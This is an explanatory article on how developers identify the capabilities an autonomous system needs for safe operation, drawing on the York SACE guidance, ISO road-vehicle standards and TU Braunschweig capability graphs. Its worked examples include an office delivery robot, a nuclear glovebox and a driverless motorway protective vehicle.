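# Identifying the Capabilities an Autonomous System Needs to Operate Safely

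## What a capability is and why safety engineers need to know them all

An autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless taxis, crewless ferries and insulin pumps that adjust their own dose. Because these machines can injure people, their developers have to show that the risk is acceptable before anyone uses them. Developers cannot begin to show this until they have decided what the machine must be able to do.

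Many of the capabilities needed to drive a conventional car safely are never specified because the driver supplies them. The manufacturer specifies the brakes but relies on the driver to notice a child at the kerb, guess what the child will do and slow down. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task at least under defined conditions, has to do all of this itself, so somebody has to specify these capabilities. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers used to assure a safe interaction between a driver and an assistance system, but now have to assure safe behaviour towards the surrounding traffic. Conventional systems also rely on a human operator to cope with situations that no one anticipated, as Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues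 (2026) note in the University of York handbook *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, but an autonomous system has no such operator to fall back on.

### Outcome, performance and conditions

The systems engineer Charles Wasson defines a capability as a "physical potential" to perform an action with a definite outcome, at a specified level of performance, for a given duration and under specified operating conditions. Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) quote this definition in *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*. "The car can brake" is too vague to meet it, but "The car can stop from 50 km/h within 30 metres on wet asphalt" does because it specifies an outcome (standstill), a level of performance (30 metres) and conditions (the initial speed and the wet road). An assessor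 needs to know the conditions because braking that is ample in a residential street may be far too weak on a motorway.

Behaviour differs from capability in that it is what a system actually does, which engineers describe as a sequence of states. A parked car, for example, has the capability to brake even though it is not braking. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes external behaviour, which directly affects other road users and can therefore cause hazards, from the internal behaviour that produces it.

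A function is a job within the system's design, such as computing a steering command from a planned path. It contributes to a capability, but identifying it does not establish how well the whole vehicle will perform. A component is a separable piece of hardware or software below the level of the system, such as a microcontroller, the example given in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the car industry's standard on faults. A car with a fault-free camera and a bug-free detection function can still lack the capability to recognise cyclists at dusk.

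### From mission to component

Capabilities depend on other capabilities. Schubert and colleagues traced some of these dependencies for the research vehicles of a German project, UNICAR*agil*. To drive a passenger across town, for example, the vehicle performs manoeuvres such as following a desired speed and stopping. Both depend on controlling the vehicle's motion along its direction of travel, which in turn depends on three lower-level capabilities: accelerating, decelerating and estimating the vehicle's own motion. These three depend on physical components. Four electric motors, one for each wheel, drive the vehicle, and hydraulic brakes slow it. To estimate its motion, the vehicle combines signals from an inertial measurement unit (which measures acceleration and rotation), a satellite navigation receiver and odometry sensors, which track how far it has moved.

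Capabilities and components do not match one to one. The motors move the car, but they can also produce negative torque to help slow it, so deceleration depends on two sets of components. Engineers therefore cannot derive the capabilities from a list of parts. They can record the dependencies in a capability graph, a diagram without loops that shows which capabilities rely on which others.

Whether the lower-level capabilities add up to the higher one is a separate question. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a car that can start, move forwards and backwards, avoid obstacles and follow driving rules. Pinto says that together these capabilities can be used to drive from one location to another, but adds in brackets that somebody should prove it. The caution is justified because the list, though only an illustration, leaves out finding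 a route.

### Rival terms

Papers on capabilities use the same word in several senses. In 2017, Nolte and colleagues adopted German definitions in which a "skill" is an activity that the system has to execute to fulfil its goals, and an "ability" is the quality level of that activity, given the system's internal state and the current situation. They also corrected an earlier paper in which a translation error had swapped the two words. *How to Drive* (2024), a study of human, remote and autonomous driving, reports that writers still do not use them consistently. Pinto uses "skills" only for the lowest-level capabilities, which deal directly with the physical world, such as an autopilot's ability to follow a trajectory.

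Driving standards prefer the term "behavioural competency", meaning a driving behaviour tied to operating conditions and to criteria for judging it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) groups competencies, abilities and capabilities as names for the potential to achieve an outcome with a specified performance. This seems sensible, and it doesn't require changing Wasson's definition.

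Some uses of the word in robotics fit less well. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) treats a capability as a coordinated sequence of behaviours, which is something a system does rather than something it could do. It divides capabilities into requisite ones, the minimal set for completing a task, and auxiliary ones, which add versatility and robustness, and it counts only the requisite set when scoring autonomy. That may be reasonable for measuring autonomy, but it would be a poor guide to safety, because a driverless taxi could complete most of its trips without being able to give way to an ambulance.

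*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) relies on an evaluation framework called LENS, in which assessors rate a system's level in each of eight general capabilities, including interaction. These ratings allow broad comparison between machines, but they don't show whether a given level is enough for specific conditions, such as a particular street in the rain.

### From operating conditions to a safety case

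The conditions in a capability's definition need their own description. For road vehicles, this is the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, traffic and other conditions that developers designed the system to operate in. The York guidance uses a more general form, the operational domain model, for any autonomous system. Salem and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the target operational domain, the conditions in which people will expect the system to work. If the target operational domain is wider than the ODD, the vehicle will meet conditions it was not designed for.

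Developers describe scenarios within the domain. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. Salem and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing while a person tries to cross. Small changes raise new questions, such as whether the person is an adult who will wait or a child who steps out beside the marked area. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no one can list every scenario for an open environment such as an urban street.

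Hazard analysis systematically searches these scenarios for ways the system's behaviour could cause harm. Under the York guidance, analysts describe a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is already on it to the car's right, and the car enters. To find such cases, analysts consider every option open to the car and compare the actual situation with what the car's software has registered. This also reveals less obvious dangers, such as the software registering a cyclist who is not there. The car may then stop unnecessarily, and the driver behind may run into it.

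For each hazardous scenario, the engineers write safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system must do to keep the risk acceptable. One example in the guidance is that the vehicle shall keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The engineers can calculate this distance from the speed, the braking performance of both vehicles and the friction of the road, and they have to record and validate those assumptions. They break each requirement down into requirements for the system's parts, design the parts to meet them and verify the result. The safety case collects all this into a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

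Accounts differ on when in this order developers define capabilities. Hawkins and colleagues have developers define the system's autonomous capabilities first, before the domain and the scenarios. In the order that Nolte and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers start from the needs of stakeholders (laws and social expectations as well as business goals), then define use cases, the ODD and scenarios, carry out the hazard analysis, and only then define behavioural competencies. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the first step in Hawkins and colleagues' order sets the broad task, for instance that a car will drive itself in traffic jams, whereas the competencies are more detailed and the hazard analysis helps to find them. In practice, developers repeat these steps several times, so a list of capabilities is both an input to hazard analysis and a product of it.

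### What the three main standards cover

Carmakers use three documents that each cover different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because a sensor fails or the software contains an error. It assumes that the intended functionality, meaning what the developers specified, is itself safe.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that can arise even when every part is working. The cause may be a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's limited range, or a specification insufficiency, which is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do. The standard's example of a gap is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out, so the system cannot process it appropriately.

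ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI components, including trained models. It addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by those components' insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors.

Under ISO 21448, a missing capability that can lead to harm is a specification insufficiency. Salem and colleagues observe that the standard requires developers to find such insufficiencies but does not tell them how. ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill this gap because, as Nolte and colleagues pointed out in 2025, developers must complete the safety analysis of the whole vehicle before applying it. Anything that analysis missed will also be missing from the requirements for the AI components. New editions are in development. A working draft of the vocabulary for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* dates from March 2026, and DIN, the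 German standards institute, lists October 2025 as the start of work on the next ISO 21448 on its project page for *Road vehicles*.

### How an omission spreads

Suppose a team is developing an ADS for town streets. The team lists four lower-level capabilities for stopping at a pedestrian crossing: recognising the crossing, detecting people near it, estimating the car's own motion, and braking. It has not thought to include judging whether a person on the pavement intends to cross.

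The analysts go down the list of capabilities and ask what would happen if each one failed or fell short. They consider a missed pedestrian and a weak brake, but not a pedestrian whom the car detects and then misjudges, because recognising intention is not on the list. As a result, no safety requirement mentions intention. The engineers who prepare training data for the perception software take their labels from the specification, so nobody labels the signs that a person is about to step out. The testers place a dummy on the crossing and confirm that the car stops. Every requirement now has a passing test, and the safety case has no visible gap. Schubert and colleagues built a monitor that estimates during the drive whether the vehicle's capabilities are good enough for a manoeuvre, but even a monitor of this kind can assess only the capabilities in its model.

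A team that worked from scenarios might well have caught the mistake, since a person waiting at the kerb is an obvious scenario to include. But teams can miss scenarios too. Hawkins and colleagues warn that if developers fail to identify a scenario within the system's domain, nobody will assess or mitigate it. They therefore require a separate argument that the list of hazardous scenarios is sufficient, and suggest supporting it with independent review and simulation. These checks help most when the reviewers have experience that the developers lack. A reviewer who only confirms that each listed item has its requirement and its test will not notice that an item is missing.

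Developers also cannot count on road testing to expose the gap in time. Pinto cites an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 10 billion miles before developers could show with confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to human drivers'. A capability that matters once in several million miles could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary test programme.

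A complete list of capabilities is hard to compile for two reasons. First, developers tend to name the top-level task and leave out many of the capabilities it depends on. Capabilities that a task requires but no document mentions are called implied capabilities. Schubert and colleagues hold that engineers must investigate various scenarios to identify them all, and *How to Drive* reported in 2024 that no graph of all the abilities needed for safe driving on public roads was available. Second, the laws and standards that developers might use to fill the gaps often describe what a system must be able to do only in general terms, which someone has to interpret before anyone can test a vehicle against them.

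## An office delivery robot and a shuttle bus: defining capabilities under the York guidance

The York guidance makes defining capabilities its first numbered activity, so it is a good test of how close a written procedure can come to a complete list of them. It has 31 activities in eight stages, which run from the operating context through hazardous scenarios, requirements and design to verification. York first issued it in July 2022, and version 1.1, of July 2026, mainly revises the last stage. The guidance deals with one system at a time and gives more procedural detail than general safety objectives such as SCSC-153B, which it recommends as companion reading.

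### What the concept document gives

In Activity 1, developers start from a concept document, which describes what users want from the system and may be a set of use cases. They use it to define what the system will do by itself and what they will leave to people. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers small packages around an office. Its developers specify that it cannot load or unload the packages, so a human operator has to do this.

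Stating this limit is useful because it makes clear who is responsible for loading. But the robot still has to stop where a person can reach it, keep still while they load it, and detect when they have finished. These are implied capabilities, and they are easy to overlook in a sentence about what the robot cannot do.

York researchers were building robots of this kind for a three-storey university building, and their papers show what the early steps produced. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) divides package delivery into four use cases: requesting a robot, loading, travelling and unloading. It identifies six exception cases for travelling, including doorways, the lift, forbidden zones and blind corners.

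The first list of capabilities in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* was much less specific. Osborne and Hawkins list identifying objects and environmental conditions, classifying the objects, working out the robot's own position, planning its mission and motion, and changing speed and direction. This would describe almost any mobile robot. They acknowledge that at this point an analyst can only hope to define capabilities at a very high level of abstraction.

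### Glass doors and children

Activity 2 defines the operational domain model, and the guidance's examples begin to show what the first list left out. A model of an office might include "doors", but lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a door made of translucent material. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the model to specify what the doors and walls are made of. In their other example, a shuttle bus runs through pedestrianised areas, so its model has to include people. They argue that it should list children and adults separately because the differences between them affect safety.

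Hawkins and colleagues present both examples as improvements to the domain model, but each also changes what the machine must be able to do. Adding translucent doors to the model means the robot needs a way to detect them that does not depend on lidar alone. With children in the model, the shuttle must either distinguish them from adults or treat everyone as a possible child. The second option requires less of the perception software but probably means driving more slowly.

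The developers have to make and record that choice. The guidance notes that they will often go back and forth between Activities 1 and 2, since the capabilities have to match the domain. However, no step requires them to identify which capability each new element of the domain calls for.

### How much detail is enough

Hawkins and colleagues consider choosing the level of detail one of the major challenges in defining a domain model. A model with too little detail leaves out differences that matter for safety, while one with too much has too many combinations of elements to analyse. For example, ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and adding one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a door is translucent, doubles that.

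Osborne and Hawkins considered starting with an exhaustive model that would classify every object by properties such as size, colour, texture and opacity, down to people's clothing and headgear. They rejected it because every entry would lead to a requirement that the robot detect and classify that thing, and the developers might build capabilities that nobody needs. They prefer to begin with broad classes, such as static and dynamic objects, and to add detail only when the safety analysis shows a need for it. For example, a model could include rainfall, but the concern may be a wet floor or a droplet on a lens, and the developers cannot tell which until they have chosen the tyres and the camera.

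This is a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but if the model contains only "people", the analysts have to think of children without a prompt. The guidance offers some help later, when analysts consider how severe each outcome would be. In one of its examples, a robot that fails to detect someone in its path might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones. An analyst who asks who could be hurt worst has a good chance of revisiting a category that was too broad.

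Developers only know the glass door's material matters if they know the robot will use lidar, and under this procedure they choose sensors much later. An experienced engineer will think of this problem during Activity 2 anyway, but a less experienced team may not find it until they analyse component failures in Activity 19. The guidance returns to translucent walls in Activity 20, where developers respond to such a finding by adding a different type of sensor.

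### The questions a robot has to answer

In Activity 3, the analysts define the operating scenarios. In one of the guidance's examples, a robot and a person approach a right-angled turn in a corridor from opposite directions. In Activity 5, the analysts break each scenario into steps and mark the "understanding points", where the robot needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is in its path. They also mark the "decision points", where the robot has to choose what to do.

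Every understanding point implies a lower-level capability, because the robot must be able to answer the question at that point. This is the closest the guidance comes to deriving capabilities systematically. Hawkins and colleagues do not describe it that way, however, and do not tell developers to add the resulting capabilities to the capability definition.

Activity 6 examines the decisions. Osborne and colleagues considered a robot approaching a blind corner with an object in its path. The robot can continue at the same speed, slow down, take another route or stop. They combined these four options with whether the hazard was there and whether the robot believed it was, which gave 16 situations. The published extract covers 14 of them. They derived six safety requirements from these situations. For instance, the robot must slow to 0.25 metres per second when approaching a blind corner,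 and the building's management system must enforce lower speeds near such corners. Another requirement is that the robot "shall be aware of blind corners on its planned path".

That last requirement covers temporary blind corners, such as one created when somebody leaves a bag against the side of a desk. The building's management system has no record of the bag, so the robot has to detect, perhaps with a depth camera, that it cannot see as far as usual from that spot. To do this, it needs information about the building's layout. The initial list of capabilities included working out the robot's own position but not comparing its present view with the usual one.

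The whole analysis produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building's management system. Osborne and colleagues compared it with a full hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more" or "part of" to each element of a model to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. The full study had 834 lines and added no requirements for the robots beyond those from the decision analysis and a smaller, targeted HAZOP.

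That is good evidence that the shorter method saves work, but weaker evidence that the requirements are complete. The full HAZOP examined the same activity diagrams, so anything missing from them would not have shown up in either analysis. Osborne and colleagues warn that a gap in the domain model could hide critical interactions, and they had tried the method on only one robot system, in a building they could largely control.

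The hazardous scenarios that the analysts write up in Activity 7 leave out the robot's beliefs, which Hawkins and colleagues regard as possible causes of the failure. "The robot keeps its speed and direction with an object in its path" therefore covers both a robot that never detected the object and one that detected it but chose badly. The harm is the same, but the first robot lacks a capability to perceive and the second a capability to decide. The report on the decision analysis distinguishes these two cases, so designers need to read it as well as the list of hazardous scenarios.

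### From outward behaviour to parts

The requirements that follow from the hazardous scenarios describe only behaviour observable from outside the system. For example, the requirement to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front is deliberately worded without mentioning the brakes. In Activity 13, engineers break such requirements down through successive levels of design, which the guidance calls tiers. The guidance illustrates the tiers with a published design for a self-driving car, which divides the car into sensing, control and actuation. Control contains perception, which divides into localisation, detection and prediction.

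At each tier, the engineers have to decide what each part must contribute, which can reveal further lower-level capabilities. To keep a safe distance, the car has to detect the vehicle in front and measure the gap. Judging whether a pedestrian intends to cross, which the imaginary team in the previous section forgot, would belong under prediction. Including a prediction component gives somebody the job of deciding what it should predict, though they may still overlook pedestrians' intentions.

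Hawkins and colleagues write that, even after this process, some of the information needed "will always remain implicit", partly because the environment is complex and partly because later design decisions call for detail that nobody could have supplied earlier. They therefore require engineers to justify that the requirements at each tier preserve the intent of those above. Engineers who discover at a lower tier that a higher one lacks a requirement should pass the missing requirement back up.

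Once the engineers have chosen actual components, they examine how these could fail or fall short in Activity 19. In the guidance's example, a passenger shuttle uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpaths beside the road. The cameras work poorly in strong sunlight at an acute angle to the road, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath. Even if the developers had listed "keep clear of the footpath" from the start, they had not specified that the shuttle must also be able to do this in low sun.

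Osborne and Hawkins found something similar when they tested their robot's sensors on a cardboard box, an office chair with five castors and a transparent container, varying the level, angle and colour temperature of the light. No single sensor could detect all three objects under all the lighting conditions. In darkness, the robot needed both its lidar and a point cloud (a set of measured points in space) to detect static objects, which nobody could have worked out from a use case about delivering packages.

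The machine also needs to monitor itself for failures. In one of the guidance's examples, the shuttle's long-range sensors fail and it continues to a safe place at low speed using its short-range sensors. To do this, it must be able to tell that the long-range sensors have failed. Osborne and Hawkins found that a combination of light at 11 lux or less, a lighting failure and a broken infrared camera would leave a robot effectively blind. They concluded that the robot needed to monitor the light level, the health of the camera and the status of the lights, and then to check that it had slowed down when it was supposed to. Stage 7 also requires developers to show that the system recognises when it is leaving its operational domain.

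### Who checks the list of capabilities?

Activity 1 is only to "define" the capabilities, whereas Activities 2 and 3 are to "define and validate" the domain model and the operating scenarios, and each produces a validation report. Activity 1 has no such report. Its closest equivalent to a check is that the relevant stakeholders must agree on the concept document the developers work from.

The safety case has the same gap. The guidance supplies argument patterns, templates that developers fill in for their own system. The patterns use the Goal Structuring Notation, a way of diagramming safety arguments that distinguishes claims, the evidence for them and the context in which to read them. The main claim for Stage 1 is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. The guidance defines the operating context as the domain model, the capabilities and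 the scenarios.

However, only two of them have separate arguments beneath the main claim. One is that the domain model correctly defines where the system can safely carry out its capabilities. The other is that developers have completely and correctly identified the scenarios relevant to those capabilities. The capability definition appears only as context, with no claim that it is complete and no evidence attached.

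Suppose the definition for the office robot omitted using the lift. The developers would then have no reason to include lift scenarios, and a reviewer could correctly confirm that the scenarios were complete for the capabilities listed. Every claim in the argument pattern would hold for the incomplete list. The real York project did include the lift, but the argument pattern did not require this.

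Later stages do not close the gap directly. In Stage 3, developers may have to justify a reduction in capability, as when a car at emergency roadworks restricts itself to keeping in its lane, but the justification assumes that the full list of capabilities is right. For verification in Stage 8, the guidance lists safety requirements, features of the domain, operating scenarios and rare edge cases for tests to cover, but does not list capabilities.

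Osborne and Hawkins describe capabilities, domain and scenarios as "tightly coupled" and develop them in a spiral, in which each round of design decisions leads to updated definitions, a new safety analysis and new requirements. A change to any one of the three means reassessing the other two. On this view, validating the first list of capabilities would achieve little, because the list is provisional. The guidance also has a feedback loop through all eight stages, so developers who discover a hazard during design go back to the earlier work.

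Stage 2 takes the domain model and the scenarios as inputs and does not use the capability definition directly, so analysts can discover a hazard even if nobody has listed the lower-level capability that would prevent it. The team in the pedestrian-crossing example worked down its list of capabilities and could therefore have missed such a hazard.

The reply is convincing for lower-level capabilities, because a missing one tends to show up when the system encounters something concrete, such as a transparent container that a sensor does not detect. It is less convincing for a whole task that the concept document omits, since the developers will have drawn up the domain and the scenarios without it. The spiral also has no test for when the list is finished. A validation report written after the last round would help with both problems and would avoid the objection that early lists are provisional.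 Reviewers could also look beyond the project's own documents. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACRED, a railway method that also uses an operational domain model and has analysts examine hazards that earlier systems encountered in the same domain.

### A trial on a nuclear glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of applying the guidance. The team used it on a glovebox, a sealed container for handling hazardous material, with two robot arms. The hardware existed, but the AI that would control it was hypothetical. Hawkins and Osborne, who helped write the guidance, also worked on the paper, so it is not a fully independent test.

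The team found that the capabilities, domain and scenarios depended closely on one another. A small change in one could force them to redo another that they had already developed to maturity. They logged each change and the reason for it, and used these records in their validation reports.

The analysis also produced requirements that imply new capabilities. In one hazardous scenario, an arm grasps a radioactive object with the wrong end effector (the tool at the end of the arm) attached. This led to a requirement that the arm shall ensure it has the correct end effector. To meet it, the system has to determine which tool is attached and which one the object needs, but a task description such as "grasp object" doesn't mention either.

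There were too many possible use cases and diagrams to cover in full, so the team concentrated on four use cases and did no hazard analysis for some of the glovebox's tasks. Mulvana and colleagues expected the AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance in the short term.

They also complained that the guidance calls for validation at every phase without giving specific instructions, and they relied on peer review to judge whether their decision analysis was complete. Version 1.1 suggests checking scenarios through review, simulation and comparison with field data. The complaint therefore applies most strongly to the domain model, for which the guidance requires a validation report but gives no method.

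The project was about 40% complete when the team reported on it. They had finished the first two stages and begun deriving requirements in the third. The trial therefore supports the claim that developers revise their capabilities as they go, but it had not reached the analysis of component failures, which, in the guidance's own examples, reveals some of the least obvious omissions. Evidence from other projects was also scarce. King and Nair (2025), in *The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, report that before they applied the guidance to their vehicle, they struggled to find evidence of its use in real-world scenarios, particularly in defence.

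## A driverless protective vehicle on the hard shoulder: breaking a manoeuvre into its capabilities

A capability graph is a single record of which capabilities depend on which. The York guidance helps analysts identify many lower-level capabilities but doesn't provide such a record. Researchers at TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany, have published work on capability graphs since 2015. One of their main examples is a driverless lorry that protects people working beside motorways.

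Crews who mow verges or clean the hard shoulder in Germany work next to moving traffic. A protective vehicle with a large warning board follows them, and trucks sometimes crash into it. Nolte and colleagues describe these crashes as a major cause of death among road workers. The aFAS project, led by the truck maker MAN, aimed to remove the driver from this vehicle. Stolte, Reschka and colleagues described the plan in *Towards Automated Driving* in 2015. A worker drives the protective vehicle to the site, joins the crew in the leading vehicle and switches on automated operation from there. The protective vehicle then follows at about 10 km/h, with nobody on board or supervising it.

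In Follow Mode, the main automated mode, the vehicle stays 80 to 100 metres behind the leading vehicle and steers by the left lane marking of the hard shoulder, which separates the shoulder from the traffic. The crew selects Coupled Mode to pass slip roads. The vehicle then drives close behind the leading vehicle and copies its movements by radio, ignoring the markings. In Safe Halt, the vehicle brakes to a standstill. Manual Mode is for driving to and from the site.

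Nolte and colleagues say that Safe Halt made the project feasible because stopping is an acceptable response in any scenario they planned for. But *Safety Analysis based on Systems Theory*, a poster on the same vehicle, lists stopping on a slip road as a hazard. The safety of even the simplest fallback therefore depends on where the vehicle stops.

The task is small by the standards of automated driving, but it was still hard to describe. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) report that they extracted the vehicle's functions by hand from a description in ordinary language. They needed several rounds because the description omitted some functions and was inconsistent about others. They also dropped the original plan for the vehicle to drive around obstacles by using the right-hand lane of the motorway,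 which proved too difficult for the project's resources.

### Building the graph

The graph for Follow Mode has the whole manoeuvre at the top. Below it are two capabilities that a roadside observer could see: following the hard shoulder and keeping a distance from the leading vehicle. In *A System’s Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues show the graph alongside the vehicle's functions, software and hardware.

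To follow the hard shoulder, the vehicle has to control its sideways motion. It must be able to turn, which requires a steering system, and to estimate its angle and distance to the lane marking, which requires perceiving the marking with a camera. It must also estimate its own motion using inertial sensors. To keep its distance from the leading vehicle, it also has to perceive moving objects, identify the leading vehicle among them, and control its speed by accelerating and braking.

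The two branches share some lower-level capabilities, so the result is a graph rather than a tree. For instance, steering and speed control both depend on motion estimation. If motion estimation gets worse, engineers can trace the arrows back to see everything it affects.

An arrow means "requires" and points from the more general capability to the one it depends on. Arrows therefore run from sideways control to both the camera and the steering system, since control suffers if either fails. In a diagram of data flow, the arrows would instead follow the lane-marking data from the camera to the steering controller, and the commands from the controller to the steering system. Bagschik and colleagues introduced the separate graph because a data-flow diagram shows that poor perception will spoil the controller's input, but does not readily show that a weak steering actuator will spoil the controller's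 performance.

Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues gave the original rules in 2015 in *Ability and skill graphs for system modeling, online monitoring, and decision support*. Engineers break each capability down into at least two others and continue until they reach ones that depend only on sensors or actuators. Requiring at least two is a useful check, because an engineer who has found only one dependency has either renamed the original capability or missed another.

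The graph must also have no loops. If following the hard shoulder required steering, and steering required following the hard shoulder, the breakdown would never reach a sensor or an actuator, and nobody could work out how good either capability was without already knowing the other. The moving vehicle does contain feedback, since steering changes the camera image, which changes the next steering command. That loop belongs in the data flow diagram, because the capability graph records only what has to work for something else to work.

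Jatzkowski, Menzel and colleagues (2021) later revised the bottom of the graph in *A Knowledge-based Approach for the Automatic Construction of Skill Graphs*. They point out that a camera, like an eye, is not a capability, so they replaced the sensors and actuators with the capabilities to acquire data and to control the actuators.

### Using the graph to look for hazards

An earlier graph covered the whole vehicle, including showing the crew its current mode. In *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2016), Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues used this graph to search for malfunctions. They applied keywords to each capability for perceiving, planning or acting, as in a HAZOP. For path planning, the keyword "physically not possible" led them to consider a planned turn that the vehicle could not make.

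This gave 37 malfunctions of 16 functions. A database combined the malfunctions with road layouts, obstacles, weather and other features of the scene, which produced 5,328 combinations for each operating mode. Filters removed combinations that were impossible or irrelevant, or that involved more than one fault. In Follow Mode, 377 combinations remained, and experts judged 170 of them hazardous.

The search could not reveal a capability missing from the graph. Bagschik and colleagues wrote that they could not prove completeness and knew of no way to measure it.

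The hazard analysis also shows why a graph for each manoeuvre is not enough. Stolte and colleagues found that if the display showed the wrong mode, the vehicle could enter the right-hand lane and cause a severe accident. Before the project began, the experts had underestimated how much work this display would need. The team also found that, even when nothing had failed, unclear responsibilities among the workers might lead somebody to activate unmanned operation where it was forbidden. The vehicle therefore needs to be able to display its mode and refuse an unsafe change of mode, but neither capability appears in the graph for Follow Mode because neither is part of following the hard shoulder.

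### From a safety goal to 0.28 metres

The most obvious danger is that the vehicle steers into moving traffic. The team's hazard analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals, and two of the goals deal with this danger.

To set priorities, the team used the ISO 26262 ratings, which combine how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. The ratings run from A, the mildest, to D, the strictest. A protective vehicle that swerves into traffic with its steering turned fully left gets a D because the crash could be fatal, the vehicle is on the hard shoulder most of the time, and other drivers would have little chance to react. The team therefore limited left steering to 3 degrees in Follow Mode, which is still enough for the gentle bends of a motorway.

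With the limit in place, the vehicle would drift into the lane more slowly and other drivers could avoid it more easily, so the rating for the remaining danger fell to B. As a result, the steering limit, which is fairly simple to build, was the only lower-level capability that had to meet the strictest standard. Perceiving the lane marking is much harder to guarantee, but it only had to meet a milder standard.

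Even a slow drift into traffic is dangerous, so the second safety goal is to always keep a safe distance from the left lane marking. For the capability to follow the hard shoulder, Nolte and colleagues therefore required the vehicle to always stay at least 0.28 metres from the marking. One level down, they required the controller for sideways motion to overshoot by no more than 0.28 metres, meaning that the vehicle may swing no further than that past its intended line when it corrects its course.

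For both requirements to hold, the planned path would have to run at least 0.56 metres from the marking, even with perfect perception. If it ran exactly 0.28 metres away and the controller overshot by the permitted 0.28 metres, the vehicle would touch the marking. Nolte and colleagues do not derive the 0.28-metre figure. They offer it as an example of how to attach requirements to a graph, and it works for that purpose. A real project would have to divide the permitted error between the capabilities instead of copying one number from level to level.

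An error budget adds up the possible errors to find how far the planned path must stay from the marking. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the camera can misplace the marking by up to 0.06 metres, the vehicle can misjudge its own position by up to 0.04 metres, and the steering can stray from the planned path by up to 0.05 metres. In the worst case, these errors add up to 0.15 metres towards the traffic. To guarantee a clearance of 0.28 metres, the planned path must stay 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.43 metres from the marking.

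Adding the three errors together is the safer choice unless somebody can show that they are independent. They may rarely all be at their worst at once. If they were independent, a statistical combination (the square root of the sum of their squares) would give about 0.09 metres, and the path could run 0.37 metres from the marking. But the requirement must always be met, and errors can share a cause. A worn marking, for example, may spoil both the camera's measurement and any position estimate that relies on it.

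The teams can also use the budget to make trade-offs. If the camera turns out to be wrong by up to 0.10 metres, either the steering has to improve or the path has to move to 0.47 metres. Engineers can set these shares of the budget in formal contracts between components.

Moving the path to the right brings the vehicle closer to the hard shoulder's other edge. *Safety Analysis based on Systems Theory* lists leaving the shoulder on either side as a hazard, as well as operating on a shoulder that is too narrow. The Follow Mode graph has no separate capability for measuring the shoulder's width. The crew could check the width before switching on the vehicle, but somebody would have to give them that job and tell them the minimum width.

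### From design graph to monitor

With no driver on board, the protective vehicle has to detect when it can no longer do its task well enough. The same graph can help with this once engineers add a way to measure each capability while the vehicle is driving. In Nolte and colleagues' terms, this turns a skill graph into an ability graph.

For the 0.28-metre requirement, the monitor tracks the estimated distance to the marking and the controller's overshoot. The true distance is not available for comparison, so the monitor also tracks the variance of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. Nolte and colleagues add that engineers need to know whether this variance is optimistic or pessimistic, because an optimistic one would let the vehicle carry on when it was already too close. The vehicle also has to check that the markings it has detected are plausible and detect when it has missed any.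 These further implied capabilities become apparent only when someone asks how the vehicle would determine whether it was meeting its requirement.

The monitor then passes the measurements up the graph. How much a weakness matters depends on the capability above it. Reschka and colleagues give the example of a car with adaptive cruise control that is close to its top speed and can accelerate at only 0.1 m/s². This hardly affects the car's capability to keep its distance from the car in front, but may prevent it from reaching the speed the driver has set. The monitor therefore needs a weight for each arrow. Nolte and colleagues also keep a history of which measurements went into each combined score, so that the monitor does not count the same evidence twice. In 2017 they were still working on how to choose and combine the measurements.

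### The 2024 prototype

Schubert and colleagues built a working monitor for one of the UNICAR*agil* vehicles. They modelled a straight one-way street with a speed limit of 50 km/h, on which the vehicle could either keep driving at its desired speed or stop. They ran the monitor on data recorded on the real vehicle and altered the data to simulate faults.

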